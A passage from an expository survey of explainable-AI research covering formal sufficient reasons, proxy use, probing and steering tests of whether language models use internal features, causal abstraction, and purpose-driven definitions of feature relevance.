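A sufficient reason with hundreds of features is of little use to a person. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes probabilistic explanations as a response to human cognitive limits. These explanations only have to guarantee the decision with high probability, such as 95%, so they can leave out features that would matter in rare cases.

The result then depends on how likely different inputs are. Suppose the required probability is 70% for the patient with a baseline of −1. If we draw the unknown marker from the whole population, the diagnosis is positive about 74% of the time, so the baseline alone is a sufficient reason. If we draw it only from people with the same baseline, the probability is 50% and the reason must include both features. The same choice separates interventional from conditional Shapley values.

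Probabilistic reasons can also be harder to find. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding a minimal one is NP-hard even for a decision tree, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Finding an ordinary sufficient reason for a decision tree takes only polynomial time.

### How large a network can be

The standard procedure starts with all the features fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a program called a verifier tries to prove that the decision can't change. If it succeeds, the feature stays free. For a neural network, each check is NP-hard. Finding the reason with the fewest features is harder still. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that this remains so even if the network is a sum of parts that each depend on only a few features. If every part depends on a single feature, as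 in x1 − x2, the number of checks grows only linearly with the number of features.

To make the checks manageable, researchers usually let the free features vary only within a small distance ε of their original values. This weakens the guarantee and can change which features are relevant. For the patient with an output of 1, changing both features by less than ½ cannot reverse the diagnosis, so neither feature is relevant if ε is below ½. If ε is between ½ and 1, either feature alone is a sufficient reason. Once ε reaches 1, a sufficient reason must include both features.

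De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier with 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 activations (the units where the network departs from a linear function). On one GPU, a standard explanation took about four hours for a handwritten digit and seven hours for a small colour photograph, averaged over three images of each kind. The digit explanations contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier ran out of time on all of these pixels, so it didn't show that any of them was necessary. The sets were sufficient within the chosen range, but possibly far from minimal.

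The same paper proposes a relaxed kind of explanation that separates pixels shown to matter from those the verifier could not resolve. Producing one took about 75 minutes for a digit and 110 minutes for a photograph. De Palma and colleagues note that such networks are small compared with many used in real applications, and they had chosen a network whose training made it easier to verify.

Faster methods meet a looser standard of minimality. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use approximate bounds on the network's output to free many pixels at once. For one traffic-sign classifier, this gave explanations averaging 322 features in 7 seconds, compared with 338 features in 185 seconds for an earlier method. They also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, though the one they used was small. *FAME*'s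 explanations are sufficient within the allowed range but may contain features that an exact verifier could remove.

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) looks for minimal sufficient sets of concepts at a layer inside the network, rather than sets of pixels. Its guarantee therefore applies to internal features, whose meaning may be unclear because one unit can mix several concepts. The method requires a linear layer, and the paper leaves transformers, the architecture of most current language models, to future work.

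## Use as a causal role inside the model

Influence and sufficient reasons depend only on which outputs follow from which inputs. By these definitions, two models that compute the same function use the same features, even if they compute it in different ways. Other researchers think that whether a model uses a feature also depends on the model's intermediate computations.

Datta and colleagues came to this view through work on privacy. In 2012 the department store Target drew criticism for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant and marketing baby items to them. A rule against using health information for advertising would achieve little if it only made the store delete a pregnancy column from its data, since a program can infer pregnancy from purchases. Datta and colleagues therefore define *proxy use* so that a program uses information Z if it contains an intermediate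 result that stands in for Z and influences the output.

### Four ways to advertise baby products

They explain the definition with a retailer that sells four equally popular products. Two of them, a1 and a2, indicate that a customer is pregnant, and the other two, n1 and n2, indicate that a customer is not. Suppose for simplicity that these signs are perfect and that each customer has bought exactly one product. The retailer could choose who sees its advertisements in several ways:

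- It reads pregnancy status from its pharmacy records (explicit use).
- It advertises to people who bought a1 or a2 (inferred use).
- It advertises to people who bought a1 or n1 (no use).
- It infers pregnancy from purchases, but also advertises to people who are not pregnant and rarely look at advertisements, in order to hide the pattern (masked use).

An outside investigator can detect explicit use by editing the pregnancy field, and inferred use by checking whether pregnant customers see the advertisements more often. Both methods can fail to detect masked use. Suppose half of pregnant customers and half of non-pregnant customers look at advertisements, and the program selects the pregnant customers who look and the non-pregnant customers who don't. It selects half of each group, so its output is independent of pregnancy, as it is when the retailer selects buyers of a1 or n1. Only the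 masked program, however, computes whether each customer is pregnant.

To find such steps, Datta and colleagues split a program into p₁, which computes an intermediate result, and p₂, which takes that result as an extra input u and computes the program's output. The program has proxy use of Z if the result of p₁ is a proxy for Z and changing u alone can change the output of p₂.

A result X is a perfect proxy for Z if there are functions g and h for which, with probability 1,

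Z = g(X) and X = h(Z)

X and Z must each determine the other. If X only had to determine Z, a customer's whole purchase history would be a proxy for pregnancy, and the retailer that selects buyers of a1 or n1 would also count as using a proxy. With enough inputs, almost any protected fact can be predicted from all of them together, so a one-way condition would rule out most machine-learned models.

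*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) applies the same definition to a bank that infers race from applicants' zip codes. US law recognises disparate treatment, the intentional and direct use of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which starts from unequal outcomes whatever their cause. Unequal outcomes alone don't reveal their cause, and the definition of proxy use is meant to locate that cause in a particular step of the program. A person must still judge whether that step is acceptable. For example, a model that predicted students' grades used short study time, a proxy for alcohol consumption, and Datta and colleagues considered this appropriate because study time is clearly relevant to grades.

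### Degrees of proxy use

Perfect proxies are rare in practice, so the definition also has a graded version. It measures the association between X and Z by

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

where H(X, Z) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the pair, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for independent variables. The measure of influence is quantitative input influence, applied to the intermediate result instead of an input feature. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some intermediate result has an association of at least ε with Z and an influence of at least δ.

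Low thresholds bring back the problem that the two-way condition was meant to solve. In the program that selects buyers of a1 or n1, the product reveals whether the customer is pregnant, but pregnancy status only narrows the product down to two, so the association is 0.5. Replacing the product with another customer's changes the decision half the time, so its influence is also 0.5. If both thresholds are 0.5 or lower, the innocent retailer's program counts as proxy use of pregnancy.

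The detection algorithm calculates both numbers for every sub-expression of a program and reports those that reach the thresholds. It finds every instance of proxy use that the chosen programming language can express. Datta and colleagues tried it on a decision tree that predicted income from US census data. They had left out marital status, but the tree used relationship status, which is nearly the same thing. When they removed that too and retrained, the new tree combined age, sex and capital losses into another proxy. Deleting suspicious columns therefore doesn't reliably remove proxies, although the new one was much weaker than the original, with ε and δ of only 0.1.

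The algorithm can miss a proxy spread over many parts of a program that each have little influence. Datta and colleagues also say that a deep neural network would be prohibitively large if written in their language.

### Why input-output behaviour is not enough

One might hope to define proxy use without inspecting the program's text. Datta and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the definition must have four properties:

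- Explicit use: if Z is an influential input of a model, the model has proxy use of Z.
- Preprocessing: if a model has proxy use of Z, it still does after one of its inputs is replaced with a calculation from the other inputs that always gives the same value.
- Dummy: adding or dropping an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- Independence: if the inputs are independent of Z, the model does not have proxy use of Z.

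The proof uses exclusive-or (XOR) again. Let X and Z be independent fair bits and let Y = X XOR Z, so any two of the three variables are independent.

1. The model Y XOR Z has Z as an influential input. By explicit use, it has proxy use of Z.
2. By Dummy, this remains true if the model also receives X and ignores it.
3. Since Y always equals X XOR Z, the model can calculate Y instead of receiving it. By preprocessing, (X XOR Z) XOR Z still has proxy use of Z.
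4. The two Zs cancel, so this model simply returns X. It ignores Z, and by Dummy, Z can go.
5. What remains is a model that receives X and returns it, and it supposedly has proxy use of Z. But X is independent of Z, so by independence it does not.

The contradiction depends on treating X and (X XOR Z) XOR Z as the same model because they compute the same function. Datta and colleagues avoid it by applying their definition to program texts, where they are different expressions.

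The theorem leaves open which property to give up. Someone who defines use as the influence of an input can reject preprocessing, but then the retailer who infers pregnancy from purchases doesn't count as using it. Someone who defines use as an association between Z and the output has to reject explicit use, because the output Y XOR Z equals X, which is independent of Z. Under that definition, the retailer with the masked program doesn't count as using pregnancy either. Looking inside the program shows that both retailers use it.

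### The price of reading the program

Once the text matters, two programs can give the same output for every input and still differ in what they use. Both of these return a patient's marker level:

- x1
- (x1 − x2) + x2

The longer program first computes y, whether the patient has the disease, and then adds back the baseline d. Both are intermediate results that influence the output, so the program has proxy use of the disease and the baseline. The shorter program doesn't have proxy use of either, because the marker level alone doesn't determine y or d. Simplifying the longer expression would remove the proxy use without changing the output for any patient.

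This dependence on wording is defensible when the intermediate result itself matters, for example because a rule forbids the store from working out who is pregnant. It is harder to defend when the wording depends only on how a training procedure happens to store its result.

The model x1 − x2 has proxy use of d under this definition because its input x2 equals d and changing x2 changes the output, even though the output equals y and is independent of d. For the version that diagnoses the disease when x1 − x2 is positive, the influence of x2 is 0.24, the chance found earlier that another person's baseline reverses the diagnosis. The program also has proxy use of y, because its final result is y. So under this definition the hospital's program uses the baseline, for much the same reason that the masked retailer uses pregnancy.

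### Information that a network encodes and information it uses

A neural network's intermediate results are long lists of unlabelled numbers called activations. Researchers who study language models often look for information in these numbers with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. An accurate probe shows that the network encodes the property, in the sense that someone can recover it from the activations, but the later layers may not use it.

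Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing the information and seeing whether the network got worse at its task. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it relied on from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common answer. For a probe with weights θ, each deletion multiplies the activations by

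P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

where I is the identity matrix.

A probe of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But deleting this information from BERT's last layer slightly raised its word-prediction accuracy, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. The accuracy of the probes was essentially uncorrelated with the damage from deletion, although a correlation over six properties is weak evidence either way.

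Deletion can lower accuracy simply because it removes so much, so Elazar and colleagues compared it with removing an equal number of random directions. For coarse parts of speech, random removal left accuracy at 89.7%, so most of the drop after deletion came from the particular directions they had chosen. For grammatical relations between words, they had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but removing as many random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so this result is weak evidence that BERT used those relations in particular.

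Another difficulty is that, in the two-feature example, removing every trace of the baseline also removes the information about the disease. Suppose a network stores the marker as activation x1 and the baseline as activation x2, and subtracts one from the other. A probe for whether the baseline is high finds x2. Deleting x2 leaves only x1, which lowers the accuracy of the diagnosis from 100% to 84%. But the marker is correlated with the baseline, so a new probe can still predict the baseline from x1. The procedure then deletes x1 too, and the diagnosis becomes a guess.

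To check whether a deletion had removed more than the intended property, Elazar and colleagues gave that property back to the model explicitly, retrained the final step and tested whether performance recovered. In the medical example, the check would reveal the excess deletion because performance would not recover, since the baseline alone contains no information about the disease.

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if it doesn't. Being able to extract a property is necessary for use but not sufficient. They deleted number information from BERT and tested it on picking verb forms that agree with their subjects, a task that requires number. They found strong evidence that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number and that it has separate encodings for nouns and verbs.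 The information passes from noun to verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence.

### Installation, removal and rescue

A more recent technique, called steering, adds to an internal feature instead of deleting it. For example, increasing an internal feature for "unfamiliar name" might make a model decline to answer. Che and Li (2026) argue in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* that this wouldn't show that the feature normally causes the model to decline, because steering can push a feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary inputs. The effect may then come from parts of the network that don't normally respond to the feature.

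They separate four claims that researchers tend to run together:

- Association: the internal feature differs between two kinds of input.
- Control: changing it changes the behaviour.
- Sufficiency: giving it a value from an ordinary input reproduces the behaviour.
- Use: the model's own computation depends on it.

Che and Li test sufficiency and use with pairs of inputs, each consisting of a target c₁ that tends to produce the behaviour and a comparison c₀ that does not. The internal feature has the value Z₁ on the target and Z₀ on the comparison. Y(c, z) is the behaviour on input c when the feature has the value z, and Δ is the average natural difference in behaviour, E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)].

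*Installation* copies the target's value into the comparison input:

ρ_install = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

*Removal* copies the comparison's value into the target input:

ρ_remove = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

*Downstream rescue* first disturbs the target input's processing at an earlier point in the network, which changes both the internal feature and the behaviour. It then restores the internal feature to its natural value while leaving the disturbance in place. With Y_U for the behaviour after the disturbance and Y_UR for the behaviour after the restoration,

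ρ_rescue = E[Y_UR − Y_U] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y_U]

A score of 1 means the edit accounts for the whole difference. Che and Li measure the strength of sufficiency by ρ_install and the strength of use by the larger of ρ_remove and ρ_rescue.

These tests and the definition of proxy use can give different results. If we pair patients who have the disease with patients who don't and exchange their baselines, a healthy patient's output changes from −1 to −1 + d₀ − d₁, where d₀ is the healthy patient's baseline and d₁ is the sick patient's. The average is still −1, so installation and removal both score 0. Exchanging the markers instead gives 1 for both. So on average the baseline carries none of the difference between sick and healthy patients, although the program has proxy use of it.

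The choice of behaviour also matters. If the behaviour is a yes-or-no diagnosis, exchanging baselines gives 24% of the healthy patients a false positive, and installation scores 0.24. Exchanging baselines between two healthy patients would cause false positives at the same rate, so this score reflects disruption rather than information about the disease. The tests also couldn't directly compare patients with high and low baselines, because the model's output doesn't differ between those groups and Δ would be zero.

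### What the tests found in three language models

Che and Li mainly examined two internal features of Google's Gemma 2 2B model that Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2025. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature is more active for films, songs, cities and basketball players that the model can recall facts about, and the other for those it can't. The behaviour Che and Li studied is abstention, where the model gives no substantive answer to a question.

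The published evidence for association and control held up. The "known" and "unknown" components separated known from unknown names with scores of 0.87 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering with the "unknown" component raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names.

Che and Li then set the "unknown" component to chosen values at the last token (word or part of a word) of each name, on 400 other questions. A value of 15.5, near the top of the component's natural range, raised abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points. A value of 117.8, which the published steering reaches, raised it to 49.0%, but the highest value without editing was 31.7. The component therefore controls abstention mostly at values it doesn't reach without editing.

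One test of the "known" component used names that have a common and a rare form, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Over 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used the common form. Copying the complete activations from the common form into the question with the rare form recovered 10.6 points of that gain. Copying only the "known" component lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, so the common name's contribution at that position came from other parts of the activations.

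Che and Li also ran the exchange tests on two other kinds of internal feature. One is a direction in the activations of Gemma and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, calculated as the average difference between activations for known and unknown names. The other is a set of 147 components that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

| Internal feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
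|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" component, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| "Known" component, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Agreement set, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The results for the agreement set are close to what we would hope to see if a model uses an internal feature. Che and Li tested the set on 232 pairs of phrases whose nouns had not been used to select it. Swapping its values shifted the model's preference almost completely from singular to plural verbs, and from plural to singular.

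The scores for the two single components are low but imprecise, because they are based on 148 pairs. The interval is −0.10 to 0.34 for installing the "unknown" component and 0 to 0.39 for removing the "known" component, so either could still have a moderate role. The experiments with natural values and rare names are better evidence that the components have little effect on their own.

In Llama, installing the direction is nearly enough to produce abstention, but removing it has little effect. In Gemma, removing the direction eliminates more than half of the difference, but installing it reproduces only about a quarter. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would reach opposite conclusions about the two models.

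### Backup components and the way a value is written in

Che and Li point out that removal can miss a component that the model uses. Suppose a model declines to answer if either of two components is on. If both are on, switching one off changes nothing, so removal scores 0. Installation scores 1, because switching one on when both are off makes the model decline. If the model declines only when both components are on, the scores are reversed.

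The Llama direction resembles the case in which either component is enough, and the Gemma direction resembles the case in which both are necessary. Other studies have found that later parts of a network can compensate for damage to earlier ones, which could also hide Llama's use of the direction. But such backups can't fully explain the Llama result, because if one component were enough, restoring it after a disturbance should bring back most of the lost abstention. Restoring the direction in Llama brought back abstention in only 13 of 50 responses.

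The result also depends on where the edit takes place. Che and Li tested a direction that governs whether Gemma refuses an instruction. Setting it to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while deleting it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Even if an edit at one location has little effect, the model may still use the direction elsewhere.

The results also depend on how a value is written into the network. The autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the components from the activations, and a decoder, which turns them back into activations. Che and Li either added the desired change along the decoder's directions, as in the table above, or searched for a change that made the encoder output exactly the desired values. The second method matched the values thousands of times more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88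 to 0.56. Later layers take the activations as input, not the encoder's output, so matching the desired values in the encoder doesn't guarantee the right activations.

Che and Li conclude that a claim of use should specify the internal feature, its location, the edited tokens, the editing method and the measure of behaviour. This makes such claims testable, but it means researchers can no longer simply say that a model uses an internal feature. Che and Li also accept that setting one component to a natural value can leave the network as a whole in a state that no ordinary input would produce, so even a high score does not prove that they have found the model's own mechanism.

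### Is there only one causal account?

The tests start with a candidate that a researcher has already chosen. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether testing every candidate would single one out. They trained a network to compute XOR and kept it small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three units each.

They found 85 parts of the network, called circuits, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where exchanging activations had the same effect as exchanging the algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

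Whether this network uses the information that "both inputs are 1" therefore depends on which interpretation one accepts. The totals may overstate the disagreement, since circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately and the same algorithm in two places counts twice. But however the circuits are counted, two different algorithms passed the same causal test.

The problem grew in larger networks. With five units per layer, the median number of readings was 910,000, although training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. Méloux and colleagues could not search large language models in this way. They think the problem may disappear at scale, but that anyone who believes it does should demonstrate it.

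They also ask whether an account of a network needs to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control the network may be satisfied with any account that lets them do so. This seems reasonable for an engineer, but less so for an auditor who has to decide whether a program inferred pregnancy, because two equally successful accounts could give opposite answers.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more extreme result about causal abstraction, the theory behind many exchange tests. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some mapping connects the network's activations with the algorithm's intermediate values, such that exchanging either has the same effect on the output. If the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The main conditions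 are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. The mapping can then carry out the algorithm's computation itself, by sending each exchanged state to activations that happen to give the required output.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed the danger on a task in which a language model must work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. With a flexible mapping, a simple algorithm for the task perfectly fitted even untrained Pythia models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only in a fully trained model. This is a point in favour of linear mappings, but the researchers see no principled way to decide how complex a mapping can be, and some networks may store information non-linearly.

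According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found such representations in small recurrent networks. The paper relates the dispute over linearity to a more basic choice about which operations on a network may count as evidence that it implements something. Che and Li make that choice before testing, by fixing the internal feature and the editing method. This prevents them from finding a fit only because the mapping is flexible, but their conclusions apply only to that feature and method.

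Many papers don't state these choices. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) reports an audit of ten papers on the inner workings of networks, none of which had a section on the assumptions needed to justify its causal claims. A second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu ask researchers to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong.

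## Defining the problem from the purpose of the explanation

The hospital's model uses the baseline under some definitions but not others, and nothing inside the model determines which definition to choose. Some researchers therefore start from the purpose of the explanation, but they reach different conclusions. Some want a separate definition for each question people want answered. Karimi thinks all these questions are about causes. Others judge an explanation by whether it helps a given audience with a given task.

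### A separate definition for each question

Haufe and colleagues describe a regulator, a physician and a developer who want different things from an explanation. The regulator asks whether a protected attribute such as sex unduly affects hiring decisions. The physician asks whether a clinical model relies on confounded features that have no biological relevance. The developer wants a list of every feature the model uses, to remove the rest from the model and its training data.

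No single explanation answers all of these questions, even for a model as simple as x1 − x2. The developer has to keep the baseline because diagnoses get worse without it. The physician needs to know that the baseline only corrects the marker and is unrelated to the disease. If the baseline were a protected attribute, the regulator would find that the model takes it as an input but produces an output independent of it.

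Haufe and colleagues propose that researchers work in this order:

1. Find out what the users and other affected people need to know.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and problems.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse in theory whether the methods meet the requirements.
5. Test the methods on data for which the right explanation is known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

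The algorithm-first approach they criticise begins at the third step. They give examples of good work on individual steps, but none of the whole process.

The second step is the hardest to check because, as Haufe and colleagues admit, no formal test can show whether a formalisation matches what the person wanted. They recommend seeking agreement between people from several disciplines. The regulator's question could easily be formalised wrongly, because "unduly" has several precise definitions that conflict.

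### Defining relevance by its absence

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives a set of definitions that could serve for the second step. Statisticians often define an effect by first stating what its absence would mean, which they call the null hypothesis. The paper does the same for feature importance by stating what would make a feature irrelevant under each notion of relevance, without trying to find one correct notion.

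In the table, X₋ⱼ means all features except Xⱼ. I is mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. R* is the lowest average error that any model of a chosen type can reach, and R*₋ⱼ is the lowest that such a model can reach without Xⱼ. The last two columns apply the definitions to the medical example, assuming that the disease changes the marker, not the reverse.

| Notion | Xⱼ is irrelevant if | Marker | Baseline |
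|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every input x | relevant | relevant |
| Marginal | I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0 | relevant | irrelevant |
| Conditional | I(Xⱼ; Y given X₋ⱼ) = 0 | relevant | relevant |
| Risk-based | R*₋ⱼ = R* | relevant | relevant |
| Causal | setting Xⱼ in the world never changes the distribution of Y | irrelevant | irrelevant |

Functional relevance is the same as influence. It also has a local version, which covers only inputs near x, and a pointwise version, which depends on whether the gradient at x is zero. Under the SAP, an important feature must be marginally relevant. Both features are relevant in the risk-based sense because removing either one raises the lowest possible error rate.

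Some of the notions coincide under certain conditions. If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, marginal and causal relevance are the same, which is why randomised trials can show that a treatment works. Conditional and risk-based relevance agree if the chosen type of model can represent the true relationship and the measure of error is lowest on average only when the model predicts the true probabilities. Functional and conditional relevance agree if the target is an exact, well-behaved function of the features and no feature is determined by the others.

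The last condition matters to the developer. Suppose two columns of the data are identical and a model averages them. Both columns influence the output, but neither adds information once the other is known. The developer can drop either column and retrain without loss, but dropping both because each is "irrelevant" would remove the information the model depends on.

### Which methods test for which notion

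Raskutti and colleagues also ask which notion a method aims at, and whether its score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in that sense. These are some of their results, assuming unlimited data:

| Method | Notion | Behaviour of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Marginal | Zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant |
| Correlation | Marginal | Zero for irrelevant features, sometimes for relevant ones too |
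| Generalised covariance measure | Conditional | Zero for irrelevant features, sometimes for relevant ones too |
| Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) | Risk-based | Zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant |
| Shapley values of the model's error | Risk-based | Can be non-zero for irrelevant features |
| Integrated Gradients | Functional, along its path | Zero for irrelevant features, sometimes for relevant ones too |
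| Causal Shapley values | Causal | Zero for irrelevant features, sometimes for relevant ones too |

The knockoffs method, which compares each feature with an artificial copy, also addresses the conditional notion. It limits the expected share of irrelevant features among those it selects. Raskutti and colleagues could not identify any single notion that corresponds to the importance scores that come with decision trees.

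The entry for causal Shapley values needs a qualification because these values measure effects on the model's output, whereas Raskutti and colleagues define causal relevance by effects on the target. For the patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = −1, setting either the marker or the baseline alone leaves the average output at 0, and setting both raises it to 1. Each feature therefore gets a causal Shapley value of ½, although neither affects the disease.

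Permutation importance is missing from their table of methods. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) classifies it by whether a score describes one trained model, the learning procedure or the process that produced the data. Permutation importance keeps the trained model, whereas LOCO removes the feature and retrains. In the medical example, LOCO with linear models gives the marker a score of 1 and the baseline ½, compared with 4 and 2 for permutation. The LOCO scores are lower because the retrained model makes the best use of the remaining features. A hospital worried about faulty baseline readings should look at the permutation scores, and one deciding whether to keep measuring baselines should look at the LOCO scores.

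A method with the right aim can still fail to find what it is meant to find. Raskutti and colleagues ran the methods on ten kinds of artificial data, each with 18 features. In one, every relevant feature had a close copy that added no further information. Correlation gave the copies high scores and knockoffs did not, as expected from the definitions. But LOCO missed features that mattered only in combination, because the models it trained did not learn the combinations.

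The same framework covers the regulator's question. Demographic parity requires the output to be independent of the protected attribute, and equalised odds requires the same independence among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires that the output would have been the same if the person's attribute had been different in the world. Raskutti and colleagues express individual fairness as a zero gradient with respect to the attribute.

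If the baseline x2 were the protected attribute, x1 − x2 would satisfy all of these fairness standards except individual fairness. If a regulator objected to the gradient and had the attribute removed, the model would become x1, which satisfies only individual fairness. So asking whether the model "uses" the attribute could lead the regulator to make the decisions less fair by most of these standards.

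Null importance specifies only when a feature's score should be zero, so two methods can agree about which features are irrelevant and still rank the rest differently.

### Is every question causal?

Karimi sorts the questions people ask into six kinds: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would have differed for another input. Karimi thinks all six have the same kind of ground truth, which is the causal model of the relevant system.

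Such a *structural causal model* has an equation for each variable that computes the variable from its causes and random influences. It also has a probability distribution for those influences. In the medical example, the baseline is x2 = d and the marker is x1 = y + x2, where y and d are random.

Karimi offers proofs that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary for answering the six questions. The argument for sufficiency, which is standard in causal inference, is that the model's equations and distributions determine what anyone would observe, what would happen after any intervention, and what would have happened to a particular individual under other circumstances.

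The proof of necessity is supposed to show that a causal model with even one wrong equation must get at least one of the six questions wrong. It depends on two choices:

- Karimi defines a correct answer as one that coincides with the prediction of the true causal model.
- Karimi assumes that any two different causal models disagree about at least one of the six questions.

Given these, the conclusion follows directly. A wrong causal model disagrees with the true one somewhere, and wherever it disagrees, it is wrong by definition. Karimi replies that the definition sets an ideal that is useful even though nobody can reach it, like the best possible classifier in statistics. An ideal can be useful, but the theorem gives no independent reason to adopt this one.

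The assumption is also doubtful. If we replace x2 = d with x2 = −d, no observation, experiment or question about what would have happened to a patient can distinguish the two equations, because d is equally likely to be positive or negative. One can still call the second equation a wrong account of the underlying factors, but it is hard to see what explanation this mistake would make worse.

Part of the proof also confuses the model's output with the target. Karimi argues that without causal information, we know only how a model's inputs and outputs are associated in the data, which may reflect a hidden common cause. That is true of the marker and the disease, but not of the marker and the output, because anyone can set the inputs and run the model. Elsewhere, Karimi assigns the question of how a model turns inputs into outputs to a causal model of the AI system itself, which for x1 − x2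 is the formula.

Even complete causal knowledge of a model doesn't settle whether it "uses" a feature. Typing a different baseline into the computer changes the output, but changing the patient's real baseline doesn't, because the marker moves with it and the difference between them stays the same. To say whether the model uses the baseline, someone still has to decide which of these changes the doctor was asking about.

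Karimi is more persuasive about questions that reach beyond the model, such as the role of the random key in the encryption example, which no statistic could reveal. Karimi also concedes that correlational explanations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases, and that how much causal knowledge a person needs depends on their objective. These concessions bring the thesis much closer to the view of Haufe and colleagues.

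### An audience, a language and a purpose

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. A model is explainable if it has an accurate representation that the audience can understand and that meets the purpose. The idea that explanations depend on context in this way comes from a 2021 paper by Merry and co-authors.

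The 2025 paper adds a test for explainability. The test treats a model as a network of operations and divides it into parts. Each part needs a hypothesis about what it does, with evidence from a mathematical derivation or an experiment, such as removing the part. Further hypotheses must explain how the parts combine, until they account for the whole model. A model that passes is explainable, but one that fails might be explainable in some other way. Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a statistical model of heart disease risk that doctors in New Zealand use.

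It is reasonable to require an explanation to state what some part of the model does. Attribution scores alone would fail this requirement, because they can only serve as evidence for such a statement. The person giving the explanation would have to write down what the scores mean, which would expose many of the ambiguities in the word "use".

The hypothesis "this step subtracts x2 from x1" is easy to prove from the formula x1 − x2. The hypothesis "this step corrects the marker for the patient's normal level" would help a doctor more, but the formula can't prove it, because it depends on how markers and baselines are related in patients. Merry and colleagues require only evidence about the model, and they point out that a model can be fully explainable and still wrong about the world. Their test can therefore confirm the less helpful hypothesis but provides no standard for judging the other.

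The standard of proof also depends on the audience, because they must accept the method of verification as adequate. Merry and colleagues compare this to peer review, where standards differ between fields. Patients and loan applicants rarely have such an established standard.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

If an explanation has a purpose, researchers can test whether it serves that purpose, but they rarely do. Only 11% of the papers in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues included a user study.

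A good test compares people who see both the AI's prediction and an explanation, people who see only the prediction, people working alone, and the AI working alone. Without the group that sees only the prediction, researchers can't tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or the prediction. Haufe and colleagues cite studies in which explanations did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. They also cite findings that people's trust in an AI after reading explanations was unrelated to how well it performed, and that explanations did not help people predict its performance. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people accepted the AI's recommendations whether or not they were correct.

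Explanations can still help in some tasks, despite these results. LIME helped students notice that the classifier relied on snow, a fault they could see at a glance in the highlighted patch. But the studies that Haufe and colleagues cite give reason not to assume that explanations will also help people decide case by case whether the AI is right.

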